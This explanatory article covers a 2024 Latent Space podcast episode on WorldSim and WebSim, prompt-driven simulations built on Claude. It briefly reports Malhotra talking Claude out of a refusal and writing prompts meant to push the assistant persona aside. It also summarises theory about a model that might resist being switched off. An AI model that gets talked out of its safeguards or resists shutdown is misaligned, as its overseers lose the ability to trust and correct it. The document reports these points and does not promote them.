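# Rob Haisfield on the Latent Space episode about simulative AI

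## The episode and the idea of a language model as a simulator

"WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI" is an episode of Latent Space, a podcast for engineers who build software with AI. It came out on 27 April 2024 and is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The people in the episode use these models to create places they can explore, such as the file system of an imaginary computer or a website that nobody has written, rather than to answer questions as most people do. The hosts call this simulative AI. Karan Malhotra demonstrates WorldSim, a prompt that makes a model act as the command line of an imagined world. Rob Haisfield demonstrates WebSim, a site where a model writes a web page for any address the user invents. The AI researcher Joscha Bach discusses both in an interview.

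### Three recordings and two versions

The episode joins separate recordings of its guests. Swyx, one of the podcast's two hosts, recorded Malhotra at the San Francisco office of Replicate, a company that runs AI models for developers. Haisfield spoke at AGI House, at an evening for programmers called the Hyperstition Hack Night (a hyperstition is a belief that helps to make itself true), and swyx interviewed Bach there the same night. A synthetic voice named AI Charlie links the parts. Haisfield opens by praising Malhotra's "incredible presentation", presumably one given at the hack night, since the demonstration that podcast listeners have just heard was recorded at Replicate's office. The only other sign of contact between the guests is a request to zoom in during Haisfield's talk, which the official transcript attributes to Bach. Nobody asks one guest about another's claims, so a reader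 who wants to know where they agree has to compare their separate statements.

There are also two versions. The podcast, with its show notes and a transcript that names the speakers, is Latent Space's *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024), and runs for 53 minutes. The video, Latent Space's *This World Does Not Exist*, runs for nearly two hours and includes a talk on machine consciousness by Bach that the podcast leaves out. The chapter times give a rough idea of how much the editors removed:

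| Part | Place | Podcast | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malhotra on WorldSim | Replicate | 9 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Haisfield on WebSim | AGI House | 11 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Bach's talk on consciousness | AGI House | none | 20 minutes |
| Swyx's interview with Bach | AGI House | 31 minutes | about 30 minutes |

Haisfield's talk was cut the most. AI Charlie tells listeners that the editors had to cut more than half of it because so much was visual, and judging by the chapter times, they cut about two thirds. They also cut some explanation that would have worked as audio, such as Haisfield's advice on which version of the model to use for which job. In the podcast, listeners hear Bach for three times as long as Haisfield.

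The full video is therefore the better source for Haisfield, but its transcript is machine-made and has no speaker labels. Several people talk over the demonstration during the hack night, and the transcript runs their remarks together with Haisfield's. The podcast transcript has labels but also many mishearings, such as "Cloud" for Anthropic's model Claude and "Karen" for Malhotra's first name. Short quotations from either transcript need some care, because some errors change the meaning. In the podcast transcript, Bach would like to see an AI equivalent to a very precocious 12-year-old, while in the video transcript of the same interview it is a very cautious 35-year-old.

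### The guests

Haisfield is a co-founder of WebSim. He says Malhotra's first WorldSim demonstration showed him the "sorcery side" of writing prompts. Malhotra also introduced him to his co-founder.

Malhotra is a co-founder of Nous Research, which began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter. The group became known for Hermes, a series of models it built by modifying openly available ones such as Meta's Llama.

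Bach is known for work on cognitive architectures, which are attempts to describe a mind as a set of interacting parts. At the time he worked at Liquid AI, a company developing a different kind of neural network, and was setting up an institute to study machine consciousness.

AI Charlie introduces Malhotra as the CEO of Nous Research, but that title is doubtful. The episode's written headline identifies him only as "of Nous Research". A year later, Schwartz (2025) interviewed Malhotra for Fortune and called him a co-founder in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*. Wikipedia's *Nous Research* article lists Jeff Quesnelle as CEO and Malhotra as Head of Behavior. By October 2026 the CEO was Dillon Rolnick, according to Dina (2026) in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*. These sources don't establish who was CEO in April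 2024, so "co-founder" is the safe description of Malhotra.

### The hosts' label and its forerunners

"Simulative AI" is the hosts' phrase. It appears in the headline, the show notes and AI Charlie's narration, but no guest uses it in either version. Malhotra talks about a simulator, Haisfield about simulating a world inside a browser and "playing pretend", and Bach about environments. The label therefore groups three people who had not themselves claimed to share an idea. It is also broad. In a later piece, Latent Space announced a second summer of simulation, this time about companies that simulate customers for large firms and advertise how closely their results match human focus groups. In WebSim, by contrast, accuracy hardly matters, because the fun is in getting a page that could not exist.

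In its 2024 show notes, Latent Space traces WorldSim and WebSim back to a few earlier projects. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, used OpenAI's early model GPT-2 as the narrator, a role played by a human in Dungeons & Dragons. In the post "Building A Virtual Machine Inside ChatGPT", Jonas Degrave of DeepMind got ChatGPT to behave like a computer's command line. Generative Agents, a 2023 paper, filled a small simulated town called Smallville with AI characters that could remember, plan and socialise.

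The hosts add that later updates to ChatGPT seemed to weaken this ability. They especially blame a change in how programmers access OpenAI's models. The older "completion" interface took any text and continued it, while the newer one expects a conversation between a user and an assistant. This is the hosts' impression, and they offer no measurements. Understanding why the change could matter requires knowing what a language model does before anyone turns it into a chatbot.

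### How a base model continues text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers take a huge body of text and have the model estimate, at every point, how likely each possible next token is. They compare the estimate with the token that really came next, then adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that this token would have received a higher probability. The penalty at each step is

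−log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 when it gave a probability of one hundredth. This stage of training does nothing except lower the average penalty. A model with no other training is called a base model.

To write with a base model, a program picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It can repeat this for pages. The process doesn't favour helpful or even true answers, because the training rewarded only a good match with what people write. In a passage that only Latent Space's video includes, Malhotra tells a mixed audience that a base model given a bunch of tweets will probably produce more tweets, and that one given forum posts will produce more forum posts. Given a question,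 it may produce an answer, but it may also produce four more questions, since questions often come in lists, or a confident wrong reply of the kind common on forums.

This makes base models versatile but rather awkward to use, because the user has to provide the beginning of a document whose natural continuation is what they want.

### The assistant persona

Companies work around this awkwardness by training the model further. Typically they first train it on sample conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully. Then people compare alternative replies, and the company uses their judgements to train the model to produce the kind they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Special markers separate the speakers' turns, so that the model stops after the assistant's reply instead of inventing the user's next message. The company or the user can also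 put a system prompt, a text that sets a role or a format, before the conversation.

Further training produces a chat model, which by default presents the same helpful character, the assistant persona, to everyone. Malhotra distinguishes this character from the model that produces it. "The assistant isn't the weights," he tells the audience at Replicate. Further training has trained the model to keep returning to one of the many characters it could continue.

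### janus's "Simulators"

Malhotra says that he took this view from other people. Its best-known statement is "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. (janus is in the episode too, as an early WebSim user whose name the transcripts give as "Janice".)

Writers on AI safety had spent years sorting possible future systems into types. An agent pursues a goal, an oracle gives true answers, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does one specific job. janus objected that OpenAI's base model GPT-3 could pass for any of these, given the right prompt, although it hadn't been trained to be any of them. It had learned a rule for how text continues. janus therefore proposed a separate type, the simulator, and used the word simulacra for the people, places and processes that appear in the text when the model applies the rule.

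The essay's main comparison is between GPT and the laws of physics. The laws of physics govern everything a student does in an exam, but if the student fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course. According to janus, people made this mistake about GPT when they took a single output as a sign of what the model knew or wanted.

A language model can continue a story about two enemies with opposite aims without sharing either aim. A good predictor will give a bad chess player bad moves, so a failure under one prompt is weak evidence about what the model could do under another. A chatbot's descriptions of itself are likewise weak evidence about the underlying model. Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, concluded that these self-descriptions belong to the simulation, and suggested that people might be similar, with the self as a character that a predicting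 brain has learned to play.

janus took seriously the objection that a base model is still an agent, whose only goal is to predict text or play roles. An agent trying to predict well would have reason to steer conversations towards easy, repetitive text and to resist being switched off. But during a base model's training, its predictions don't affect which text comes next, so such steering isn't rewarded. This seems a good argument about base models, but it gets weaker once developers train a model on the results of its own output, as in reinforcement learning.

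More recent supporters accept the limit. WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025), in *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*, restate the theory as the claim that language models generate text without goals of their own, and that any apparent agency comes from the simulacra. They expect less danger from a model single-mindedly optimising for an alien goal, and more from misuse and failures to steer the simulation. They say this could change if developers adopt training methods that produce more agent-like systems. They write only that "further research is needed" on small predictions that an experiment could check now. So the simulator idea is close to a plain description of how a base model works, but for models trained further it is a way of looking at the system that still needs evidence.

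This matters for the episode because WorldSim and the WebSim pages that Haisfield generates on stage both run on Claude 3, which is a chat model, as Malhotra tells the audience. He says the WorldSim prompt is meant to make the assistant "take a back seat" so that the user can deal with the simulator directly, "or at least what I like to consider directly". The prompt clearly changes what Claude writes, but a demonstration can't establish whether it gives the user access to the simulator behind the assistant or only gives the assistant a different role to play.

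### Hyperstition

The word "hyperstition" in the hack night's name relates to the same mechanism. In a footnote to the show notes, Latent Space quotes a definition of hyperstition as "a collective self-fulfilling prophecy" and an explanation of why it might apply to language models. A model gets its probabilities from what people have written, so how it describes the future depends on how people have written about the future. If people then act on what the model writes, or if its output itself shapes events, old stories about the future help produce it. The hosts compare this with reflexivity, the idea that beliefs about a situation can change it.

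This is a plausible account of how such a loop could work, but nobody in the episode traces an actual case from story to model to event. Malhotra included a statement that hyperstition is necessary in his WorldSim prompt for Claude, and he explains it as poetic phrasing meant to make the model less constrained. Swyx, talking to Bach at an event with "hyperstition" in its name, doesn't define the term and says only "whatever hyperstition is".

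## Rob Haisfield: simulating the web in a browser

Haisfield presents WebSim as a variation on Malhotra's WorldSim. He tells the hack night audience that the basic premise was to simulate a world inside a browser instead of a command line. Most people have never used a command line, which shows only text, but almost everybody can use a browser, and a web page can also hold pictures, buttons and working programs.

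### The hackathon project

Haisfield met his co-founder, Sean Lee, through Malhotra. Lee had built prototyping tools at Google. The two made the first version of WebSim at the Mistral Cerebral Valley Hackathon. Latent Space calls it a one-day project that should have won. According to *20 Minutes into the Future with Websim*, an essay on the Starholder blog, they built it in a weekend and hadn't set out to. WorldSim had appeared only at the end of March 2024, so WebSim was less than a month old when Haisfield gave what the podcast calls the first talk about it.

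South Park Commons' profile of the founders, *Websim*, lists a third co-founder, the game developer and toolmaker Max Bittker. It gives Haisfield's background as behavioural product strategy (designing software around how people actually behave), gamification and "tools for thought". The talk fits that background, since he says little about how language models work and a lot about what the audience could try next.

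### From an invented address to a page

When someone enters an ordinary web address, the browser requests a page from the server, the computer at that address. If the server has no such page, it returns a 404 error. A page is text in up to three languages: HTML for the content, CSS for the appearance, and JavaScript for scripts, the small programs that make the page respond to the user.

WebSim keeps the languages but replaces the stored pages with Claude. The user types an address into a second browser drawn inside the real one. WebSim sends the address to Claude with a system prompt, and Claude writes the code for a page to suit that address. The real browser then displays the page and runs its scripts, as it would for any other site. Links on the page lead to more invented addresses, so clicking one sends Claude a new request. According to Latent Space, WebSim also intercepts whatever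 the user submits in a form, such as a name and password, and the model writes a reply.

Claude's output apparently also depends on the page the user came from. When an audience member wants a page about that night's hackathon, a speaker in the video says it will be funnier to start from the futuristic AI page already on screen than from WebSim's home page.

An address makes a good prompt because real addresses often summarise their pages, giving the site, section and subject. WebSim also accepts plain English, but Haisfield likes addresses partly because he feels, without having measured it, that using one "ups the immersion for Claude". The system prompt has become less prescriptive. In the video, a speaker from WebSim says the team used to request modern CSS in the prompt but found this too limiting. Claude often uses modern CSS anyway.

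Users can also steer the model with URL parameters. On an ordinary site, a parameter such as page=2 does something only if a programmer has written code to handle it. WebSim has no predefined parameters. Claude treats each parameter as an instruction and guesses what it should mean on that page, so users can make up their own, such as "tone it down a notch", which works with or without "=true" after it, and even get the punctuation wrong.

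In his best example, which is also one of his first, Haisfield asked for Wikipedia in a universe where octopuses, not humans, were sapient, because he was curious how octopuses would use computers. When the encyclopedia described various techniques, he added a parameter asking for a table view, and the page listed them in columns. Then he added secrets=revealed, and the page went "a little wacky", he says. Its styling changed slightly and new text appeared, sometimes hidden in the background colour. He kept alternating between normal pages and their secret versions.

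A programmer could have built the table view parameter in advance, because it rearranges material, but nobody could have written code for the parameter that reveals an octopus encyclopedia's secrets, because the secrets didn't exist until Haisfield asked for them.

### Invented content

Much of what Haisfield shows is fiction, including the octopus pages. In another example, he started with OpenRouter, a real service that gives programmers access to many companies' AI models. He pasted the main slogan from its website into a WebSim address and asked for a dramatically different theme, clickable links, and effects when the mouse passes over an item. He then set the year to 2035, and WebSim produced a list of the models OpenRouter would be offering by then.

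In an early demonstration described in the Latent Space show notes, the hosts "logged in" to Elon Musk's Gmail account and read emails an imaginary Musk had received. They called it hilarious and impressive. No real account was involved. Claude responded to the login form by writing a page in which the login had succeeded.

The hackathon page shows how little such content is tied to anything outside the model. Asked for the evening's top ten demos, Claude lists projects including Omnipedia, a "hypertextual storyteller" and a sentient city. Somebody points out that reloading the page would give "a whole different top 10". The list would change because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Haisfield marks the page as a favourite to keep it. He warns that anyone who enters the same address in their own account will get something entirely new, so people who want to show others a page have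 to share a link to the saved version.

### Working code

Other pages contain programs that really run. Claude writes the program once, and after that the browser does the work.

The clearest case is a copy of Figma, a program for designing screens and graphics. Dylan Field, Figma's co-founder, had posted his attempt to open Figma in WebSim, and Haisfield suggested a small competition to improve the result. At first the copy couldn't do anything. A user called Neil got it to draw rectangles, but they disappeared. He then told WebSim, in ordinary language, to make the canvas work with particular HTML features and to put familiar drawing tools on the left. The result looked like a Windows 95 version of Figma. On stage, Haisfield drew in it and saved the picture as a file on his computer, so it was a real drawing program, though a tiny one compared with Figma.

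Ivan Vendrov, who worked at the image-generation company Midjourney, made another while Haisfield was talking. A friend of his had installed a browser extension to flip the webcam picture, because video calls swap the left and right sides of a face and this apparently makes some emotions harder to recognise. Vendrov's page flipped the picture and then showed both versions side by side. He went on to ask for a four-by-four grid, a funhouse mode and an insanity level of 9,000. The page now warned that webcam flipping "may cause existential crisis", but the camera kept working. (Swyx later describes this to Bach as a face-swap app, which doesn't match the demonstration.)

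Pages could use the webcam because Haisfield and Lee had allowed WebSim to run scripts, and scripts can request device access from the browser. Audience members had also seen pages request access to motion sensors and, in a radar simulator, the user's location. Haisfield says some people had speech-to-text working.

The most extravagant demo is a moving cloud of particles that Haisfield introduces as a five-dimensional interface and "a completely novel UX" (user experience). Its maker, who is in the room, explains that he got the fourth dimension by asking Claude to extend the display into time, and the fifth by asking for something even higher-dimensional. It took some tinkering because Claude couldn't see the result. At one point it ran the time axis straight back into the screen, where a viewer couldn't make it out.

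The display worked as an animation. Its maker also connects it with a key that would let the brain reach the model's "latent space", the internal numerical space in which a model represents what it has learned. He says he once thought he saw LeBron James in the display shortly before James trended on Twitter. He admits he doesn't know how sound the physics is. Working code isn't evidence for the story that comes with it, and in WebSim the same model readily generates both.

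### Live data from the real web

Some pages contained current information, which surprised the audience. In the video, Haisfield opens a word cloud made from news headlines, including ones about the campus protests over Gaza and a toddler who had crawled through the White House fence. Someone asks how this is possible, since Claude's training data ends at a fixed date.

A user asked for an AJAX request, which lets a page fetch data after it has loaded, and named CNN's RSS feed, a machine-readable list of the site's latest stories. Claude wrote a script containing the feed's correct address, which it must have learned in training. The browser then fetched the headlines, so Claude didn't need to know the news. Another user asked for an image from the top of r/wholesomememes, a Reddit forum, and got real ones by the same method.

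Haisfield says Claude "hallucinated" the correct feed, although people normally use that word for a model's false statements. Nothing checks an address before the script uses it, so a wrong guess will probably give an empty page or the wrong item. The method works best for locations that appear often in the training data. As a precaution, Haisfield specifies "no video" when he asks for examples. Otherwise, he says, Claude may embed a YouTube video, and it will "definitely be a rickroll", the Rick Astley song that pranksters have linked to for years.

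The headlines in the word cloud linked to real articles, which a user could reach by copying the links into their actual browser. Clicking a link inside WebSim instead opened a page that Claude had just made up. The demonstration includes no label to tell the reader which pages were invented.

### Failures and the choice of model

The talk includes several failures, most of them only in the video. Haisfield opens a site from the list of imaginary hackathon demos that the transcript calls "New Sphere Navigator", presumably Noosphere Navigator, after the idea of a sphere of human thought. The site is presented as a way to explore the global mind. He enters "abstraction" and a made-up word, "eigenstruction". The page displays a message that it is searching, but nothing else happens.

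Haisfield says that it would normally work, and suggests adding an instruction to the address to turn the button into a form. This makes sense because WebSim passes forms to Claude, while a button that only runs a script is limited to what the script does, and this script seems only to make the announcement. He gets round the problem by putting the search terms into the address himself. The new page describes a region of ideas including category theory and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, though some of this doesn't come out properly either.

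An audience member asks how to take the navigator out of WebSim as an app. The download button provides only the HTML of a single page. The graph and text would remain, but the links would lead to 404 errors because there is no model outside WebSim to write the next page. Somebody calls this missing part the "homunculus", and the person who asked would like to keep it. The reply is that the team is working on it.

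Haisfield kept switching models for reasons of speed and cost. Claude 3 came in three sizes: Haiku, the smallest and fastest, then Sonnet, then Opus, the most capable. He uses Opus to invent the list of hackathon demos, then switches to Haiku to add links without changing the rest, since that job needs no imagination and Haiku is much quicker. For the page of search results he picks Sonnet, which he thinks people underrate. Early users, including janus, noticed some inconsistencies but took a day or two to realise that they weren't using Opus. His rule of thumb, based on a few weeks of heavy use of all three, is that Opus "can just handle much more complexity". He offers no further comparison.

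### What Haisfield claims

Haisfield's main claim is that every address works. "There's no 404s, everything exists," he says. Paul Kinlan's *I spent an evening on a fictitious web* also describes a web with no 404s and no unregistered domains. Kinlan, who leads Google's work with outside developers on the Chrome browser, visited an imaginary version of his own site, copied a time-zone tool because he had a meeting to arrange between New York and Mountain View, and built a globe showing the populations of major cities. He calls the result mind-blowing, though it took him a while to understand the site.

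But an address "works" in WebSim if something appears, which is a weaker test than people apply to the real web. A 404 error can be useful because it shows that the server has nothing at that address, and WebSim can't show this. Its globe will display a population for every city whether or not Claude's figure is correct. This hardly matters for an octopus encyclopedia, but it could for a time-zone tool.

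Haisfield also says that web pages give language models "far greater tools for expression". His example is a page he made about twenty minutes before arriving at the event, in which each word appears in a font chosen to suit its meaning. He then turned it into a generator that does this for any text. His slides are another example, a WebSim page with other WebSim pages running inside it. A chatbot limited to plain text could do none of this, so his claim is sound up to a point. One limit, shown by the particle display, is that Claude was writing code for pictures it never saw.

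Haisfield's third claim is about the people who use WebSim. He once told a user that WebSim can make you feel as if you're on drugs, but that you are really "playing pretend with the collective creativity and knowledge of the internet". This is a modest description for such an excited talk, because he credits the material to the people who wrote the web and calls the activity a game.

He also invites the audience to share links and remix each other's pages, which he thinks "might be kind of fun". He says users often surprise the team with what they get WebSim to do. The Figma copy shows how remixing can help, since Haisfield didn't make it and it improved from one version to the next. However, he chose his examples from a list of "awesome use cases", so they show WebSim at its best and don't indicate how often ordinary requests went wrong.

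Looking at the navigator's strange background in the video, Haisfield says that "in a sense, Claude is a bit more creative than the average web designer", but takes it back almost at once: "I didn't say that." He says instead that a lot of design on the web looks the same. That claim is easier to defend, because professional designers have clients who want a site that customers will recognise and understand, and WebSim users don't have to worry about that.

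He makes no claim about AI risk or consciousness in either version. He says Claude is "smart enough" to understand a badly written address, but only to explain why users needn't worry about their syntax.

### From invented pages to shared apps

Within months, WebSim was changing from a place to browse into a place to make things. *Meet Websim*, a Tom's Guide review written when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Anthropic's best model, describes a home page full of other users' apps with a prompt box at the top. The reviewer, Nigel Powell, typed "create missile command game please" and had a playable version of the old Atari game in seconds. He used further prompts to add a restart button, a high score and a 3D desert landscape. After two hours at most, he had a game he enjoyed but still found "a bit janky".

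The company now spells its name Websim, and by August 2025 its instructions, *The Guide*, started with projects. A user opened an existing project or began a new one, then changed it through prompts. Several features dealt with problems from the hack night. Every project kept a version history, so users no longer had to remember to save a good page. When Websim detected an error it might be able to fix, it showed a warning icon that users could click to ask the model for a repair. If the same error kept coming back, *The Guide* recommended returning to a version that worked. Projects could also store data permanently and connect several users at once. They could call a language model from within a page, which restored a version of the homunculus.

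Remixing had become "a main social feature", according to the guide. Anyone could copy a public project and alter it, and the original owner could adopt the changes, with attribution recorded in the project's history. Users could choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others. Free models had no limit, while standard ones cost 100 credits a run. According to the guide, credits existed because running the models is expensive. Users earned them by completing quests, coming back every day, playing other people's projects and making popular ones of their own. This kind of gamification is close to Haisfield's earlier field, although the guide doesn't identify who designed it.

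On a careers page from about the same time, Websim describes its mission as building "the YouTube of software", where people "create and evolve living apps". The company says it has an office in New York's Chinatown and tens of thousands of users. Websim's *Platform Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement dated 3 July, repeats the mission and describes a role building hosting that is safe, fast and easy to copy from. Hosting lasting apps requires pages that stay the same and behave predictably, unlike an encyclopedia that changes whenever somebody reloads it. Remixing is the part of the 2024 talk that remains clearest in these plans.

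## Karan Malhotra and Joscha Bach: simulated worlds, and environments in place of chatbots

WorldSim, which gave Haisfield the idea for WebSim, began as a prompt that anyone could paste into Claude, whereas WebSim was a website from the start. Malhotra tells the audience at Replicate that WorldSim is technically "just a cool prompt", though he thinks it is functionally a lot more. He also explains why such a short prompt would have such a large effect.

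### Malhotra's argument

Malhotra treats the assistant persona as "something drummed up by the weights", which still hold what the model learned from code, tweets, video transcripts and everything else in the training data.

He then claims that this material forms a usable model of the world. Learning that a thrown ball lands and that a ball floats on water helps a model predict text about a ball. A large model has learned a huge number of such regularities, and they mostly fit together. It uses them to predict what happens next in a made-up situation, and Malhotra calls the result a simulation of an imagined world. The user supplies a few constraints and the model fills in whatever usually goes with them, which it can do without being right about any particular fact. This is the strongest part of his argument, since it explains how a single line can produce a whole place.

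Malhotra gives Claude the beginning of a command-line session to continue. He doesn't say why he prefers this to, say, a novel, but one advantage is that a computer answers a command with just a list of files or a line of output, which leaves no natural place for an assistant to greet the user, apologise or offer further help. He also wraps everything in XML tags, labels in angle brackets that Claude's training has made it good at following.

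The prompt refers to the assistant in the third person, a practice Malhotra took from Anthropic. Amanda Askell, whom he describes as one of the company's prompt engineers and ethicists, had published Claude's system prompt, which uses "the assistant" where a prompt for GPT-4 would use "you". Malhotra takes this as a sign that Askell also separates the character from the simulator. She may well do so, but a developer could write this way for other reasons.

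He finds Claude easier to work with than GPT-4, where he says you have to "punch your way through" the assistant. Anthropic trained Claude on a set of written principles, and he thinks a user can get it to question them. He demonstrates only Claude, so the comparison rests on his own experience.

### A universe with Twitter in it

Malhotra begins in an imaginary Documents folder and uses two commands, one to move between folders and one to list their contents. Claude lists the usual folders, such as downloads and pictures. When he moves again just to see what happens, Claude writes that he has entered a secret administrator password and shows him a folder of hidden truths. He hadn't asked for either, but he says "Claude kind of gets my intentions."

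He ignores the hidden truths and says that the system should have a folder called companies. The folder contains Apple, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Without being told to, Claude then opens Anthropic's folder and a classified folder inside it, which contains a program called worldsim.exe. Malhotra guesses that Claude is interested in the company that made it. Shortly afterwards he gives a more mundane and better explanation, that a predictive model fills a folder with whatever probably belongs there. People who explore a strange computer in a story nearly always find a secret, so a secret is also a likely continuation.

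When Malhotra runs the program, Claude welcomes him to the Anthropic World Simulator and lists commands for creating, changing and destroying things. Someone on Twitter had objected that .exe is the wrong file extension for this kind of system. Malhotra replies that he is a prompt engineer and it works. The extension doesn't matter because Claude is only simulating the program.

He creates a universe, with its physical laws encoded and consciousness set to "on", and then asks for Twitter. Claude reports that it is launching the fail whale, the picture Twitter used to show when it broke down, and rates the potential for echo chambers as high. But Malhotra hasn't said when Twitter should begin, so it begins with the universe. After 100,000 steps humans appear, still in caves, and start to join. By the time anyone posts a tweet, he says, Twitter has existed for 4.5 billion years, and flame wars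 break out immediately. He blames himself for not setting the constraints. (The figure is roughly the age of the Earth. The universe is about three times as old.)

He then looks up Elon Musk in the simulated Twitter. "I don't expect these numbers to be right," he says, and he tells the audience not to expect it either. In a plausible but invented event, Musk posts something cryptic about Dogecoin and the crypto markets move.

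Malhotra thinks WorldSim could also be useful. He creates a fashion focus group of cloak experts and asks them about a cyberpunk cloak. They find it fashionable "in a dark, avant-garde way" and mention a current taste for capes and long dusters. Malhotra agrees because he likes dusters. But cloak experts were unlikely to dislike a cloak, and nobody compares their opinion with what real shoppers think.

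He admits that he doesn't know how good the answer will be, and suggests adding real market data. A user could tell the model what people liked in a given year and how they reacted to a Balenciaga piece in 2022, then ask how they would react to something else on a particular date. With more information, he says, "it'll constrain better and better". Each new fact does make some continuations less likely, but the remaining answers could still be false, because the data might be irrelevant to the new item or the model might weigh them badly. He doesn't try the method with any market data.

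Someone in the audience suggests a character from *Mr. Robot*, a television drama about a hacker. Malhotra asks Claude for the show's hero, Elliot, along with a computer and a stock market. He expects Claude to refuse on copyright grounds, but it supplies Elliot's surname, Alderson, and has him considering how to redistribute the world's wealth. Someone asks whether the computer and stock market distracted Claude from refusing. "We would only find out if I remove them," Malhotra says, and he leaves them in. When Claude refuses a later request, he argues it out of the refusal.

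The session also looks smoother than an ordinary user's might. The full video from Latent Space shows Malhotra working in a program that lets him regenerate a reply, save a conversation, or rewind to any earlier point and continue differently. These functions suit exploration, and he recommends them to anyone building an interface, but they also let a user drop dull branches.

### What became of WorldSim

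Nous Research dates the original prompt to 15 March 2024 and its own command-line simulator to 23 March. Copies had appeared by then. On 19 March a programmer, tmc (2024), set up *worldsim*, a tiny program that opened a similar session from the user's own terminal, and credited Malhotra's post. The sample session also takes place at Anthropic, but the folders are different, and one text file contains a warning to visitors that small disturbances can shift reality. Malhotra had said that his friends' versions of WorldSim came out differently from his.

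The public WorldSim site soon went offline. AI News' *Meta Llama 3 (8B, 70B)* (2024), a digest of online discussions from 19 April, describes hundreds of messages from people waiting for it to come back. They connected the shutdown with an attack that used excessive and manipulative input, and expected the new version to have limits and fees. One member offered people paid Discord subscriptions if WorldSim didn't return by midnight.

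It was still offline four days later, according to AI News' *Perplexity, the newest AI unicorn* (2024). By then users had moved to substitutes such as Super WorldSim, and some had set up Discord bots that let a group decide what would happen in a world. Others were drawing up family trees, spanning millions of years, for invented species. Many thought such simulations would come to depend on open models, which no single company can switch off.

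Nous Research (2024) did provide for fees in its terms of service, dated 18 April. It describes a platform "designed to work as a game" and reserves the right to sell credits for it. Buyers can't get refunds, and they lose any remaining credits if the company retires the application.

In mid-2025 Nous Research's *Simulators* page still listed WorldSim, alongside the later projects God&S8n, Doomscroll and TEE. The company's release list labels several of these later projects social or autonomous agents. By August 2026 Nous Research was promoting Hermes Agent on its home page, an AI agent that keeps what it learns about a user between sessions.

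### Bach on environments

Bach found WorldSim and WebSim important for a reason that neither of their makers gives. swyx points out that researchers like Bach have mostly tried to simulate minds, while the demos at the hack night simulate worlds. Bach replies that a cognitive architecture reduces a mind to a set of boxes, which are at best a starting point, because in a real mind nearly everything connects with everything else. He says a large enough language model can generate much of that complexity on demand. His examples are WorldSim and WebSim, which he says "pretend to be complex software".

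Bach means this literally. An ordinary program has a state, which is the stored values that describe its situation, and rules for moving from one state to the next. Banking software stores a balance, subtracts a withdrawal and shows the result. In the simulated software Bach describes, the model makes up the interface and much of the state on the spot. After a dramatic change, it makes up something new to match, as if a transition had taken place.

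Malhotra's universe is a good example. Claude wrote that 100,000 steps had passed and then described what a world with humans in it would contain, without running any process in which humans evolved. The session's text is the only record of that world, so anything not yet written down is still undecided. Bach's description fits WebSim less well once Claude has written a working script, because the browser then stores real values and follows real rules.

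He is most fascinated by the move from agents to environments. He thinks the chatbot format made ChatGPT successful. GPT-3 could already continue almost any text, but far fewer people used it in everyday work before OpenAI gave them someone to talk to. The format also made the system hard to turn into anything except a chatbot. He says WorldSim and WebSim bring back GPT-3's ability "to be anything", so a user can ask for an environment as well as a character in it.

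Bach compares the language model to a processor. A processor carries out very simple commands, which programmers combine into whatever they want. A language model takes complex commands in ordinary language and turns them into something like a running program. He says it can "in principle" do anything the user can express. The comparison captures how general the model is but leaves out reliability. A processor gives the same result whenever it runs the same commands on the same data, whereas WebSim gives two visitors to the same address different pages.

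He also says that these tools are close to becoming the Commodore 64 of generative AI. The Commodore 64 was a cheap home computer of the 1980s that let many people write their own programs for the first time. Bach argues that a technology changes when ordinary people can control it well enough to play with it. He expects everybody to use these tools all the time if developers scale them up a little and get the details right.

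### The square cat

Swyx brings up Devin, a programming agent equipped with a command line, a browser, an editor and a planner. He says it is the most interesting agent he has seen apart from self-driving cars. He imagines asking a future version for a better learning algorithm and seeing it reinvent the transformer, the design behind current language models. Bach objects that Devin's model has already read about transformers. He wants to know what such a system can do that wasn't in its training data.

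Bach gives a WebSim page as an example. Someone had asked for a version of the websites that show photographs, generated by a different kind of AI, of cats that don't exist. Claude couldn't produce a photograph, but it could write code for shapes, so it drew a big square with a vaguely cat-like face. The page described this as a hyper-realistic cat generated by an AI. Bach calls it one of the first cases of AI creativity "that you cannot deny".

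Bach considers it creative that Claude, lacking the normal means of making a picture of a cat, found another way without having a good idea of what a cat looks like. But the cat isn't a very strict test of his own standard, because the web is full of simple animals drawn in code and Claude had probably learned from some of them. Bach is more sceptical about the caption. When swyx suggests that Claude may be learning to defend itself against people's expectations, Bach replies that it might have copied the words from similar sites.

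Asked whether all this is art or something bigger, Bach calls it "serendipitous, playful, open-ended engineering". He thinks it becomes art when the aim is to capture a conscious experience. He admires janus, who wrote "Simulators", as a kind of performance artist who treats talking to language models as first contact with something alien.

He has reservations about the rest. A WebSim page may be a good web app, or it may only look like one, with "stub functionality". A stub is a placeholder for a function that programmers will write later, like the navigator button on which Haisfield's demonstration got stuck. Bach says both projects are in their infancy, although he suspects the next version of Claude might be able to generate everything Devin does when a user needs it.

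Bach is harsher about writing. He says an automatic book-writing system made by somebody he calls Jeremy "curls my toenails", because it produces what he would write if he were making books up "instead of actually deeply interfacing with reality". He likes that WebSim makes things up on the spot, but a book is supposed to be about something, and its author has to care whether it is right. Bach doesn't know how to get a model to care. He sees a gap between a system that completes tokens as it was trained to and one that seems to be really trying.

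### Who gets the powerful models

Swyx asks whether companies will stop people from exploring these environments by training every model as a chatbot. Bach worries more broadly that "the whole thing ends". He thinks the big AI companies have an incentive to build artificial general intelligence for themselves while giving everyone else a "child proof application". He feels that being able to use Claude for something like WebSim is "too good to be true" and wonders whether it will last.

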